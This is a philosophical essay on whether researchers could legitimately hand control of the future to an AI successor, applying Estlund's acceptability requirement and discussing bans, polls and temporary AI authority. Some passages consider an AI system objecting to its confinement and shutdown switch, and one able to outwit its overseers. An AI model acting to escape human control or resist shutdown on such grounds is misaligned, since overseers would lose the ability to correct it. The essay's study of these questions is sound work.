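Governments and laboratories could find out in advance how often there is no time to ask by holding unannounced drills in which a simulated system misbehaves. They would record how long someone with public authority takes to make a decision and how soon the simulated harm becomes irreversible. If the decision nearly always came before the harm was irreversible, researchers couldn't claim they had no time to ask in emergencies of that kind. If it came too late, a legislature would have a good reason to give someone standing power to shut systems down.

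Anyone who claims that only a handover can prevent a disaster should have to say what the disaster is, when it will happen, why no smaller measure would stop it, and how people would get control back. People who welcome succession and people who dread it could then examine the same claim. If both groups concluded that the disaster was coming and that only a handover would prevent it, refusing to help would begin to look like Joe's refusal. If only those who welcome succession were convinced, the researchers would have to show that they were persuaded by the danger and not by their hopes for the successor.

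## Whose objections to being succeeded have to be met

On Estlund's view, the engineer at the power company can defeat the researchers' justification because her doubts are neither crazy nor vicious. A religious believer might object instead that God put the earth in human care and that nobody may pass the task to a machine. Someone else might have no theory and simply want humanity to survive and keep running its own affairs. A third person might doubt that any AI system is conscious, and fear that a future full of them would have no conscious beings in it.

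Under the acceptability requirement, the researchers have to meet these objections only if they come from qualified points of view, so successionists have a good reason to argue that some of the objections don't. The second objector is the obvious target, since Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a speciesist for much the same preference. If a speciesist is like a racist, her point of view isn't qualified and the researchers can ignore her objection.

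### Excluding too many or too few

Estlund excludes some views so that bigots can't veto just laws. In one of his examples, a law gives every adult the vote, and the person who opposes it believes that black people are a hostile alien race from another planet. He also thinks it would be odd to discard a sensible justification because Nazis can't accept it.

Everyone who will be coerced has something at stake, so Estlund may still seem to exclude too many people. His answer depends on whether the critic means possible objections or actual ones. It is always logically possible to object, so if every possible objection counted, no law could be legitimate, which he finds absurd. He doesn't think it absurd to count every actual objection, even though hardly any law would then be legitimate. A person's refusal of sex, for example, is decisive even if the reasons for it are irrational or immoral.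 He doubts that state coercion works the same way but can leave the possibility open, because his requirement is only a necessary condition. Objections from disqualified people might still defeat a justification that meets it, on some other ground.

If people may refuse to be replaced for any reason, just as they may refuse to be touched, then even a bigot's refusal would stop the researchers. This would limit what the researchers could gain by disqualifying objectors.

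The opposite complaint is that Estlund excludes too few people, because he lets mistaken objections defeat correct arguments. He replies that even if Christianity is true, that does not settle whether the state may make people study the Bible. Jay (2009), in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy*, thinks this leaves a stalemate, because Estlund has identified the premise about legitimacy that his opponents need, but they can go on asserting it.

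Jay also reads the complaint about excluding too many as a demand for a criterion. He points out that after a traffic accident, knowing first aid is usually enough to put someone in charge, so Estlund has to explain what makes politics different. Estlund can partly explain the difference by appealing to the duty to accept direction in an emergency. But that duty doesn't determine whose doubts count when there is no emergency, and Jay is right that a distinction without a stated basis can look arbitrary.

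### Judging without a general rule

Like Copp and Gaus, the philosopher David Enoch objected that the requirement lacks positive support, and he added that Estlund draws its boundaries ad hoc. Estlund (2009) answers the first objection in *Reply to Commentators*. He argues that every argument starts from some premise without further support, and that it is more useful to ask what is wrong with the premise than to keep asking what supports it. He adds that one way to test a premise is to reason from it.

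Estlund answers the second charge by comparing his position with Enoch's. Enoch thinks we should judge political systems by their consequences. He also thinks subjecting atheists to Catholic doctrine is bad, and he can defend that opinion without a complete theory of which consequences are good. Estlund argues that, similarly, we don't need a complete theory of qualification to see that some views are disqualified and others are not. He believes a general principle lies behind these judgments but doesn't claim to have found it.

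This is a fair reply when people agree about the cases, but they disagree about the person who prefers that humans continue. A successionist may think this person resembles the racist, while the person's friends think she resembles the atheist who doesn't want to live under Catholic law. Without a general principle, neither side can easily show that the other has misjudged her.

Steven Wall raised a different doubt, about all principles of this kind. In *Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?* (2002), he argued that if political power needs a justification that reasonable people can accept, the principle requiring this needs such a justification too. Since reasonable people disagree about the principle, it seems to fail its own requirement.

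### A requirement that applies to itself

Estlund sees no paradox in a requirement that applies to itself. For example, a rule that all rules must be publicly posted applies to itself, and it meets its own requirement once someone posts it. But a requirement can also fail its own test. Suppose that power needed a justification acceptable to all redheads. Many redheads would reject this principle, for the same reasons as everyone else, so by its own standard nobody could use it to justify anything. Such a principle passes only if all members of the chosen group believe that they, and only they, are owed an acceptable justification. Estlund calls such a group insular.

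A group can be insular without being the one whose objections have to be met. Estlund mentions that a sect such as the Branch Davidians might be insular. So might a club of successionists who thought that only people with no attachment to their own species deserved a say. Their version of the requirement would be acceptable to everyone it counted as qualified, just as Estlund's is. He concludes that he must claim that his account of who is qualified is true, as well as acceptable to those it includes.

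Copp asks why rejecting the requirement should disqualify him. Estlund grants that Copp may be reasonable in the ordinary sense, but he thinks this sense is too forgiving, because not long ago people who were reasonable in that sense disagreed about whether the races and sexes were equal.

In answer to Copp, he first imagines Mary, whose other views are decent but who thinks that nobody who is mistaken about anything is owed an acceptable justification. It seems right to disqualify her, so at least one belief about who is qualified can disqualify a person. He then argues that Mary's mistake is serious because it concerns who is owed a justification, which is the central matter in the theory. A qualified person must hold the correct view on central matters, such as the equality of the races and sexes, but may be wrong about other things, such as whether there is a god or whether the mind is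 physical. The requirement is itself a principle about who is owed a justification, so a qualified person must accept it.

Estlund claims only that this answer is not ad hoc, since he can give reasons for it without mentioning the theory's need for it. Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, objects that once accepting the true standard is part of the standard, everyone who is qualified accepts it by definition, whatever it turns out to be. He thinks this effectively exempts the standard from the test, and so makes the theory dogmatic in the way Estlund wanted to avoid.

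Lister also shows how hard it would be to pass the test honestly. Suppose views run from 0 (ban AI research) to 10 (hand over control tomorrow), and each person recognises as reasonable any view within three points of her own. If the qualified views are those from 2 to 8, people at opposite ends don't recognise each other's views. If they are those from 4 to 6, everyone in the group recognises everyone else's, but someone at 4 also recognises views between 1 and 4, which the standard leaves out. For the group to recognise exactly its own members' views, the person at 4 would have to accept a view at 6 and reject one at 3.9.

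Lister considers the reply that people could agree on a rule but disagree about whom it covers. For example, redheads might all accept that redheads count but disagree about whether Andrew is one. But Lister expects barely reasonable people to have different ideas of reasonableness from everyone else, whereas people with faintly red hair need not have unusual ideas about hair.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that unreasonable people count too, because political power affects their lives just as much. Lister replies that unreasonable people lose only the power to block a justification. They keep their votes and their freedom of speech, and their well-being still matters. That is some reassurance in a democracy, but a handover to AI could take away their votes as well.

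### The believer and the doubter

Estlund gives two examples of permissible error, one about God and one about the mind. They nearly settle the cases of the believer and the person who doubts that AI systems are conscious. Either person could be wrong, and their objection would still defeat the researchers' justification.

For her objection to count, the believer has to recognize that people of other faiths, or none, are also owed a justification they can accept. If she thinks the state should enforce God's will whether or not others can accept the reasons for it, she makes much the same mistake as Mary. This would disqualify many devout people. But Estlund counts any possible qualified objection, so it is enough that a more tolerant believer could object to succession on the same religious grounds. That believer's religious doctrine can defeat the researchers' justification, though she couldn't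 use it to justify ruling them.

The doubter's objection is especially awkward for anyone who shares Faggella's hopes, because Faggella's argument requires a conscious successor. Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that an objection is not qualified if the person who makes it ought to concede that it applies equally to the alternative. The doubter can't prove that other people are conscious either, but he knows that he is conscious and that they have brains like his, so he has more reason to doubt machines than people. He therefore seems qualified, unless the evidence one day becomes so strong that only a crazy person would doubt that a particular system is conscious.

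So even if the researchers dismissed the objection of the person who simply prefers humans, they would still have to answer these two. Her objection matters too, because her preference is probably common and no argument about God or consciousness would change it.

### Whether preferring humans is like racism

"Speciesism" is the psychologist Richard Ryder's word. Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that people wrongly give less weight to the interests of animals because they belong to other species. Turned against someone who doesn't want AI to succeed humanity, the argument runs as follows:

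1. A racist's objection doesn't count, because he gives some people's interests less weight on account of a trait that has no moral importance.
2. Being human has no moral importance in itself either.
3. Someone who prefers that humans continue gives the interests of AI systems less weight because they are not human.
4. Therefore her objection doesn't count.

Bernard Williams rejected the comparison with racism in *The Human Prejudice*, a 2006 essay published after his death. He denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. We are important to ourselves, and he saw nothing surprising or shameful in that. If he is right, nobody could occupy Sutton's "point of view of the universe". Williams also thought that racists are seldom content to give "he's white" as a reason by itself, so they add false claims about intelligence or character. But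 people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason, for example when they explain why they rescued a stranger.

He then imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who understand us well and conclude that this part of the universe won't improve until they remove us. Some humans might be persuaded and want to help. Williams's question for them was "Which side are you on?", and the same question could be put to the twelve researchers.

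A racist could ask the same question, so it can't by itself distinguish loyalty to humanity from loyalty to a race. Being more candid about their reason wouldn't make racists any better. G. A. Cohen offers better support in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), where he argues that we have reason to keep a valuable thing that exists, even when we could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. A person who loves an old forest can refuse to trade it for a superior one without claiming that hers is the best. Similarly, someone can want humanity to continue without thinking that humans are better than AI systems. Cohen's argument would also give people a reason to preserve a valuable AI system that already existed.

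Shelly Kagan's *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016) helps her less. Kagan argues that Singer failed to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. But he also suggests that most people really favour persons, along with beings that could have been persons, rather than humans as such. On that view, an AI system that was a person would count for as much as we do.

Her objection can be qualified even if none of these defences is correct. When critics dismissed Estlund's worry that educated voters might share some unknown bias as speculation, he asked whether the worry was "not only erroneous but egregiously so". A wish for humanity to continue hardly seems egregious. But a successionist can answer that sexism once didn't seem egregious either, and Estlund now disqualifies it. Pointing to the decent people who share a preference is therefore not enough to show that it is qualified.

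The third step is easier to challenge. Estlund's clearest examples of disqualified people believe that their race has a right to rule other races, or want to subordinate others. Someone can want people to go on existing and governing themselves without believing in such a right or wanting to subordinate anyone. A mother who refuses to exchange her children for cleverer ones doesn't think the cleverer children matter less.

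Another opponent of succession might hold that people may own AI systems and delete them for fun because the systems aren't human, even if they are conscious and can reason about justice. This view resembles racism, and the charge of speciesism might well disqualify her. But the researchers can't extend that charge to everyone who agrees with her that AI should not succeed us.

Even the stronger version of the charge faces the problem of self-application, because an account of who is qualified must itself be acceptable to all qualified points of view. If the account excludes people for prejudice against AI systems, the doubter will reject it, since he doesn't think an AI system is someone who can be wronged. The account's defenders could exclude him too by making acceptance of it a condition of being qualified. Estlund could hardly object to this, because he does the same thing himself. He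 would have to argue that their account is false, and he has no general theory to argue from.

### If nearly everyone were disqualified

Suppose the charge succeeded against everyone who prefers humans, and nearly everyone prefers humans. Lippert-Rasmussen describes a similar case, a state in which almost all citizens are Nazis. The few who are not believe, correctly, that they know better than the Nazis what should be done. Only the Nazis deny this, and their denial doesn't count, so the requirement does not stop the few from ruling.

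He allows that the few might still not be entitled to rule, since other conditions might not be met. But he argues that if Estlund accepts their rule, Estlund is a kind of epistocrat who disagrees with other epistocrats about how many people to exclude. To win that argument, Estlund would have to say much more about who is qualified.

Lippert-Rasmussen adds that qualification is a problem whether it is absolute or relative to the other views in a community. Everyone might fall below an absolute standard, and the requirement would then not stop the least bad from ruling. If the standard is relative, one view in a decent community might be so much better than the rest that it disqualified them.

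A successionist could say that humanity is in a similar position, with a few unprejudiced people who see that AI should succeed us and billions of speciesists who don't. But Estlund counts possible objections, so he can answer that a decent person's objection would count even if every living person were disqualified as a speciesist. No decent person would deny that the few judge better than the Nazis, but a decent person could easily deny that twelve researchers judge succession better than everyone else, as the believer and the doubter would.

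### Whether successionists are qualified

People can hope that better beings will come after us without being crazy or vicious. When Sutton says that change should be voluntary, he seems to accept that other people are owed more than a correct argument. A successionist who accepts this and would wait for others to agree has a good claim to be qualified.

The twelve have a weaker claim if they think being right is enough. They would then reject the requirement, so Estlund would disqualify them by the same rule he applies to Copp. Disqualifying them would not prove that they are wrong about succession.

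Some arguments for succession are also hard to reconcile with human equality. If a being deserves to control the future because it is more intelligent, it is hard to see why clever people shouldn't control everyone else's lives. A successionist can avoid this problem by holding that all persons have equal standing, and that intelligence makes the future more valuable without raising anyone's standing. But then the people alive now have the same standing as their proposed successors and are still entitled to a justification.

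A qualified successionist can defeat justifications for power over him, and he may complain that refusing succession is itself a use of power over him. This doesn't give him any right to impose succession on others.

### People who don't exist yet

Copp prefers a weaker requirement, which Estlund describes as covering only the qualified views that some present or future citizen actually holds. Estlund points out that Copp doesn't claim this change would affect any of his uses of the requirement. The change could affect succession a great deal, because a successor could shape future citizens.

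If the researchers' system raises every child to be content under its rule, nobody will object once the present generation has died. On Copp's version, the system would then have removed the objections to its own continued power. But a child who might have wanted self-government still counts on Estlund's version, even if the system has made sure that no such child grows up. This is a good reason to prefer Estlund's version here, and it doesn't depend on his argument that people need room to change their minds.

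Under the requirement, people who never exist have no complaint, because nobody has power over them. If the system persuades everyone to stop having children and humanity dies out, the objections have to come from the people who lived under its influence. A qualified objection would also stand even if future people were grateful for succession and thought our objections foolish, just as the atheist's objection would stand even if a thousand Catholics were tolerant.

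One could object that we already rule over people who have no say, such as children. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that because children can't vote, a state might spend too much on the diseases of old age and too little on schools. But children can change the laws they dislike once they grow up, whereas the descendants of people who lived through a handover might never be able to.

### AI systems with views of their own

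Estlund writes about power over people, but his reasons don't obviously depend on biology. If an AI system has conscientious views about how others may treat it, and can be wronged by coercion, it seems to be owed a justification too. The passwords and the shutdown switch would then give the researchers power over the system as well as protect everyone else. The researchers would have to justify that power in terms the system could accept if it were qualified.

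This would give the system a complaint about its confinement, but not authority over the engineer. She would still be owed a justification for any power it had over her, and a system that denied that she was owed one would be disqualified for the same reason as Mary.

The number of AI systems wouldn't matter either, because under the acceptability requirement a billion copies of an objection count no more than one. If each system had a vote instead, a company could win an election by running a billion copies. The company also couldn't remove the objection by training the system to be happy with its treatment, because the objection would still be possible.

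Including AI systems would still make it much harder to decide who is qualified. Our judgments about Nazis and atheists rely on long experience of people, and we have little such experience of artificial minds with unfamiliar needs. A system might reasonably object to permanent human control, while the engineer reasonably objected to control by the system. The requirement would then rule out both kinds of control. People and AI systems would need an arrangement both could accept, perhaps one in which neither governed the other.

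### What would settle where the line falls

Philosophers could test proposed criteria for whose objections count on cases that successionists and their opponents already agree about. The two sides would write down their verdicts on the Nazi, the atheist under Catholic law, the parent who favours her own children, and the patriot who wants his country to survive but doesn't want to conquer another. They would then look for principles that fit these verdicts and apply them to the person who wants humanity to continue. If every principle that dismissed the Nazi's objection but counted the parent's and the patriot's also counted hers, the charge of speciesism would not justify ignoring her. If equally good principles gave opposite results in her case, Jay's suspicion that the line is arbitrary would be hard to reject.

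Interviewers could also ask people who oppose succession whether they would still oppose it if the systems were conscious, and whether it would then be acceptable for people to own them. The answers would show how many objectors are attached to humanity and how many think nothing else matters. This would be important under Copp's version of the requirement, which counts only actual views, but would make no difference under Estlund's.

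A well-tested theory of consciousness with clear implications for machines would help more. If it implied that the researchers' system felt nothing, the charge of prejudice against the system would be much weaker. If it implied that the system was conscious, the doubter would have to give up his objection or risk being disqualified. People could then no longer treat the system as mere property, but they could still decline to be replaced by it.

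## Whether the same requirement also forbids refusing succession

On Estlund's view, one qualified objection is enough to defeat the researchers' justification. But a successionist who respects other people's views can also be qualified, and he objects to leaving humans in charge. If his objection counts as much as the engineer's, the requirement seems to forbid both handing over the future and refusing to, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

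### "Because there are more of us"

Caplan raised a version of this problem in the 2006 Cato Unbound debate. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability*, he wrote that "because I know best" seemed to him a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". In *The Bossy Majority*, he added that if it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, it is even more arrogant to do so when you don't. A parliament that votes to keep AI under human control bosses the twelve researchers around, and by assumption it knows less than they do.

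Caplan also suspected that Estlund's defence of democracy was circular. Estlund lets reasonable people reject an expert's claim to rule, so somebody has to decide who is reasonable. If a view counts as reasonable because many people hold it, Estlund has assumed that popularity confers a right, which is what a democrat has to prove. If it counts as reasonable for some other reason, much of the public may not qualify. Caplan regarded the average American's economic views as at least moderately crazy and vicious, and he asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund would call it too unreasonable to rule.

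Estlund counts even a possible objection that nobody holds, so popularity can't be his test. Even if most voters turned out to be crazy, the engineer's sensible doubts would still defeat the experts' claim. But Caplan is right that the majority needs its own justification, and finding fault with the experts doesn't provide one.

In *Knowing and Ruling* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund argues that when many people talk and think together about a political problem, they can do at least better than random, and that saying so doesn't rank anyone above anyone else. In his 2011 reply to critics, he claims that of the methods people can defend in generally acceptable terms, democracy is the best at reaching good decisions. Better methods may exist, but they are too controversial to justify imposing laws on people.

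Estlund admits that he has no systematic account of how deliberation improves voters' judgment, so this is another of his provisional assumptions. He also makes the claim only for voters answering the same question, such as what is just for their community. If each voter on succession asked only whether she would be better off, billions of people would each be answering a different question, and his argument would give no reason to trust the result.

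### Objections that apply to every option

Under what Lippert-Rasmussen calls the coherence requirement, an objection to one scheme is not qualified if the objector accepts, or ought to accept, that people must have either this scheme or a particular alternative, and that there is no reason to think the alternative avoids a similar objection. He argues that if power must be justifiable to the people under it, some scheme has to be able to pass that test, and none could pass if an objection to all of them were enough to defeat each one.

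He is objecting to Estlund's worry that educated voters may share some unknown harmful trait. Votes must be either equal or unequal, and the electorate as a whole may also have such a trait.

Thomas Mulligan defends a similar rule, called the viability constraint, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*. He holds that an objection that nobody could justify a political arrangement to all reasonable people is sound only if it doesn't apply to every plausible arrangement. An objection to epistocracy therefore fails if it would also defeat democracy.

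To show how an objection could defeat both, he starts from the best case for majorities, Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is right 52 per cent of the time, a majority vote among more than 2,633 of them is more reliable than a despot who is right 98 per cent of the time. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each voter is right only 48 per cent of the time, a majority vote among that many is right about 2 per cent of the time.

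Mulligan thinks people could reasonably believe that voters' biases cancel the benefit of having more people vote. He cites Caplan's findings that voters undervalue markets, foreign trade and labour-saving methods, and are too pessimistic about the economy. He also cites studies that found racism cost Barack Obama votes in 2008. This is better evidence of bias than Estlund offers against the educated, who he suggests may have a harmful trait that nobody can identify.

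Lippert-Rasmussen's rule is easy to apply to succession, because people will either keep the power to take back control or lose it. Some of the engineer's objections to a handover also count against human government, and others don't:

| Objection to the handover | Does it also count against continued human control? |
|---|---|
| The people deciding may share a bias that nobody has noticed | Yes |
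| Nobody knows how it would turn out over a million years | Yes |
| It relies on ranking twelve people's judgment above everyone else's | Not if everyone has an equal vote |
| Nobody could remove the ruler | Not where people can remove their governments |
| The successor may not be conscious | No |

The rule disposes of the first two. The others still stand, so the researchers may not go ahead.

But a successionist can also find objections that apply to only one side. He may say that humans have always been cruel to animals and to one another, and that a kinder system would not be. The engineer can't reply that the system is cruel too, because in the opening case it isn't. The coherence requirement removes objections that the two options share, but each option may still face an objection of its own. The viability constraint has the same limitation because it examines objections one at a time.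 Five objections could each defeat a different one of five arrangements, leaving none.

### Equal power as the default

Estlund avoids this deadlock in ordinary politics by treating equal and unequal votes differently. Any majority has power over a minority, but people with more votes than others also have formal and permanent power over the rest. In a passage that Mulligan quotes, Estlund says this additional power carries an "extra burden". If nobody can meet that burden, everyone gets just one vote.

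Mulligan thinks this argument fails for several reasons. Estlund defines democracy as the actual collective authorisation of laws by the people subject to them, and Mill's scheme seems to fit that definition, since everyone in it votes. Estlund could fix the definition by requiring equal votes. Mulligan also points out that Americans already live under federal agencies that make rules with criminal penalties and don't have to follow public opinion. But Congress can abolish those agencies.

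Mulligan also finds democracy invidious. He spent four years in the military and six as a CIA case officer, and he resents the political influence of demagogues who regard him as a coward and an idiot. Most people can sympathise, but his complaint is about how some citizens treat others, whereas a law that gave him fewer votes than his neighbour would be an official judgment about him.

Lippert-Rasmussen's remaining reply is harder for Estlund to answer. If anyone who claims power over others has to justify it, the default is to have no government at all. He also doubts that equal authority has any special status as a default. Estlund can respond that people have a duty to set up a public system of justice, so they can't remain without a government. But that duty only supports having a government, and equal voting would still need its own justification.

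Mulligan sees three ways to respond to the deadlock. People could conclude that no government is legitimate, give up the idea that power must be justifiable to all reasonable people, or define "reasonable" more strictly. He prefers the last and would exclude objections that rest on conjecture, though he doesn't offer a full definition. Under a stricter standard, the engineer couldn't object merely that the researchers might have some unknown flaw. She could still object that nobody outside the lab can check their reasoning, because that is a fact about her situation.

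So it is doubtful that we can start from equality without defending it. Estlund's remark about permanence is more useful, because someone who loses an equal vote may win the next one, which is a reason to accept equal voting even if it is not the default.

### Whether leaving humans in charge is neutral

"Refusing succession" can mean several things, and some of them are much harder to justify than others. The researchers might simply leave the controls on. This places no other person under their power, and a successionist who wishes they would lift the controls has no more right to insist than the engineer would have in the opposite case. (The system itself may have a complaint, if it is the kind of thing that can be wronged.)

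A law against imposing AI rule on other people would coerce successionists, since those who broke it could go to prison. But Caplan's reasoning helps to justify such a law. He argued that when a panel of economists stops a majority from imposing a tariff, the panel is mostly preventing the majority from bossing consumers around. A legislature that stops twelve people from entering their passwords likewise prevents them from putting everyone else under a new ruler. Successionists who think succession should be voluntary could accept this law.

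A ban on building such systems at all goes further, because it also restricts people who have no plans to impose anything. It would stop a laboratory that wanted only a tool for finding new medicines, or a thousand volunteers who wanted to live on an island under an AI's government and leave everyone else alone. Supporters of the ban would have to justify it by the danger to outsiders, which qualified people disagree about.

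On Estlund's view, that disagreement doesn't make the ban illegitimate, because the procedure that produced it, rather than the ban itself, needs an acceptable justification. In *Democratic Authority Within Limits* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he argues only that a majority's mistake isn't always enough to justify overruling it. A legislature could therefore pass the ban as it might pass a law on explosives, and successionists could campaign to repeal it.

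In Ball's gradual scenario, leaving people alone would produce succession, and keeping humans in charge would require laws forcing companies to retain human managers. Those laws would need a justification too. Because human control can also require exercising power, anyone who wants to favour it has to find some other difference between handing over control and refusing to.

### What is done to people and what is withheld from them

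A person who lives through an unwanted handover loses her share in governing the world she lives in, while a successionist who doesn't get his way loses something he hoped for. People generally need a stronger justification for taking something away than for declining to provide it, which is why a patient may refuse an operation even for a bad reason, but having a good reason doesn't entitle her to one.

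The difference is less clear when the decision affects everyone. Suppose a town wants to flood a valley to make a reservoir. The valley's residents would lose their homes if it went ahead, and the town would go without the water if it didn't. The residents have much the stronger complaint if the town wants the water for fountains, but not if the town's children are dying of thirst. It matters what is being withheld and whether anybody has a claim to it.

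The successionist's wonderful future resembles the fountains more than the drinking water, because nobody who exists now has a claim to a cosmic civilisation run by machines. But if advanced AI would cure a disease, the people dying of that disease have a serious complaint against a ban on building such AI. They would need a handover only if no system under human control could find the cure. So the distinction between doing and withholding supports refusing to hand over control much more than it supports refusing to build advanced AI.

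### What people can take back

People who refuse a handover can usually accept one later, but a permanent handover can't be reversed. A refusal can also become permanent, though. The opportunity may disappear, and people who would have lived to see a cure may die before others reconsider.

A ban might also create a power that nobody could remove. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes a debate about this between Dean Ball and supporters of a ban. As thezvi understands Ball, stopping superintelligence would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power, which would be worse than not stopping it. Another participant replied that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Neither side can settle this without a specific plan for enforcement. But if Ball is right about what enforcement would take,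 a ban loses the advantage of being reversible, and successionists could object to the enforcer for the same reason that the engineer objects to the AI.

A handover might be temporary. Rost considers a superintelligent authority with a limited task. People could override or dissolve it, and would have to reauthorise it at regular intervals. He compares it to the Roman dictatorship, an emergency office with a six-month limit. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the office, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned.

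According to Rost, the institution worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than everyone else, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered for staying on. None of these conditions would hold for a system that could outwit its overseers. He therefore requires that identifiable human institutions be able to override such a system using only the abilities they have. A legal term limit is not enough if, by the end of the term, people need the system's help to remove it.

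The case for refusing succession is strongest when people can revise the refusal but not the handover. This is probably true of most proposals, including the researchers' plan, but someone has to check each one.

### Room for a change of mind

Estlund counts possible objections because people change their minds. He calls this the "space to change" argument, and it makes permanence especially important.

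A defender of actual consent can answer that if someone withdraws her consent tomorrow, the policy will stop being justified tomorrow, but today's consent can still justify it today. Estlund replies that a policy meant to last can't be justified today if there is reason to fear that a reasonable change of mind would leave it unjustified later. For most policies, the defender's answer seems at least as good as Estlund's reply, because a legislature can repeal a law that people have come to reject. The answer doesn't work for a permanent handover, because people couldn't reverse it by withdrawing their consent.

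If Estlund is right, the researchers' system could not legitimately rule for good even if every adult on earth voted for it. A voter might later reasonably come to believe that God forbids the arrangement, or that the system isn't conscious after all, and nobody could then justify its power to her. Copp and Gaus both find it plausible that unanimous consent is enough to make power legitimate. But even without Estlund's full requirement, anyone who thinks consent has to continue must conclude that the vote can't legitimize a handover that people couldn't end by withdrawing their consent.

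A permanent handover differs from the ordinary irreversible choices that people are entitled to make, such as having children or undergoing operations that no surgeon can undo, because those choices leave them in control of the rest of their lives. It is closer to selling oneself into slavery, which Mill thought a person could not do because he would be using his freedom to give up all further use of it. A successionist might prefer the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew that he would later want the wrong thing, but his crew untied him once they had passed the Sirens.

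The argument doesn't rule out every irreversible policy, because Estlund requires only that a policy have some justification that no possible qualified objection defeats. Governments eradicated smallpox for good, and it is hard to think of a qualified objection that anyone might later raise. A permanent handover could meet Estlund's requirement only if every qualified objection to the handover lost its force, including the believer's and the doubter's.

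A majority has even less claim to authorise one. Estlund accepts that a majority's authority has limits. It may not boil anyone in oil, for example, and he doubts that the need to protect democracy explains every such limit. He finds it hard to say exactly where the limits are, but his treatment of unequal votes suggests one that would apply here:

1. Equal voting escapes the extra burden because it puts nobody formally and permanently under the power of others.
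2. A permanent handover would put the people who voted against it permanently under a power they had rejected.
3. So a vote for a permanent handover would carry the extra burden, even if everyone's vote counted equally.
4. Qualified people could reject any justification offered for it, so nobody could meet the burden.

Majorities do make some decisions that are very hard to reverse, such as leaving a union or founding a state. But the people who lose an independence referendum still have votes in the resulting country. In a 2006 post for Cato Unbound, Estlund distinguished bossing people from bossing them around. He said the second phrase suggests a limitless power to give arbitrary orders, and he denied defending that kind of power for a majority or a panel of experts. If a majority lacks it, it is hard to see how a majority could give that power to a machine.

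A majority might still authorise a temporary handover, as long as people could really end it. The same reasoning limits opponents of succession. If a majority made a ban on AI succession impossible to repeal, the ban would stand even if successionists later won the argument.

### Requiring both expert agreement and public support

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems. In a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories ask whether we should develop minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and say that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

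Judges and central bankers are often unelected, and their decisions can still bind people, so the word "unelected" doesn't quite identify the problem. Elected bodies define a central bank's purpose, question the people who run it, and can replace them. Nobody outside the lab has these powers over the twelve researchers. The letter also contains no argument against an epistocrat who says he trusts the technology leaders more than the politicians.

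The letter says more about when to build than about who decides. It says laboratories should develop powerful systems only "once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with more confidence required for systems that could have larger effects. The signatories don't say who "we" are, but they endorse OpenAI's suggestion of independent review before training, in which experts would examine the laboratories' plans.

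The Future of Life Institute's later proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, gives experts a more definite power. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep the system under control, and if there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the statement's supporters. The number of signatures is uncertain, since one copy of the statement's website shows 71,390 and Rost gives more than 133,000.

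Under this proposal, building superintelligence would require approval from both scientists and the public. Peter's worry about making expertise necessary for authority has less force here, because if the scientists couldn't agree, governments would keep all the authority they have now and nobody would build the system.

If a legislature created the scientists' veto and could repeal it, the scientists would owe their power to the voters, and the voters wouldn't have to accept that scientists are generally wiser. The veto also covers whether a system is safe and controllable, a question on which scientists have some claim to expertise. The statement gives them no special say on whether humanity ought to have a successor.

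The two conditions are not a procedure for approving AI succession, because a system that people can control has not taken control from them. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence was controllable and the public supported building it, both conditions would be met, but the researchers would still have no permission to remove the controls. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, repeats the two conditions and adds that humanity must remain in control. It also says that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". These principles would conflict if humans chose to delegate every decision. Since the declaration calls human control "non-negotiable", its signatories presumably think such a choice would be void.

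Neither condition is easy to measure. Experts already disagree widely about AI's dangers, so a few determined sceptics might prevent a consensus for decades, depending on whose agreement counts. A reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Perhaps none has, but people could give up most technologies they came to dislike and might not be able to give up a superintelligence.

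Public support is also easy to overstate. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports an American poll that the institute released with the statement. In the poll, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But someone can be undecided, or want some regulation, without opposing a race.

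In another poll, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely American voters considered pairs of opposing statements, and more than eight in ten favoured human oversight of AI. Both polls come from an organisation that campaigns for human control, and both covered only the United States. They are some evidence that Americans want human control, but the opposite result wouldn't authorise a handover.

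Developers could also try to create the public support themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that people would not get angry and stop it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) If a good advertising campaign persuades the public to say yes, the public's veto has not protected anyone. The word "buy-in" makes this problem easier to overlook because it suggests that someone else has already made the decision.

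Rost describes a more modest role for expertise. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, provided they were warned about its limitations. Judges could consider its predictions but could not let them determine the sentence. The researchers could similarly give a legislature evidence about their system and let it decide. Rost doubts that this division of roles would last if the adviser were a superintelligence, because judges can depart from advice only while they can still form their own opinion.

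### What would settle it

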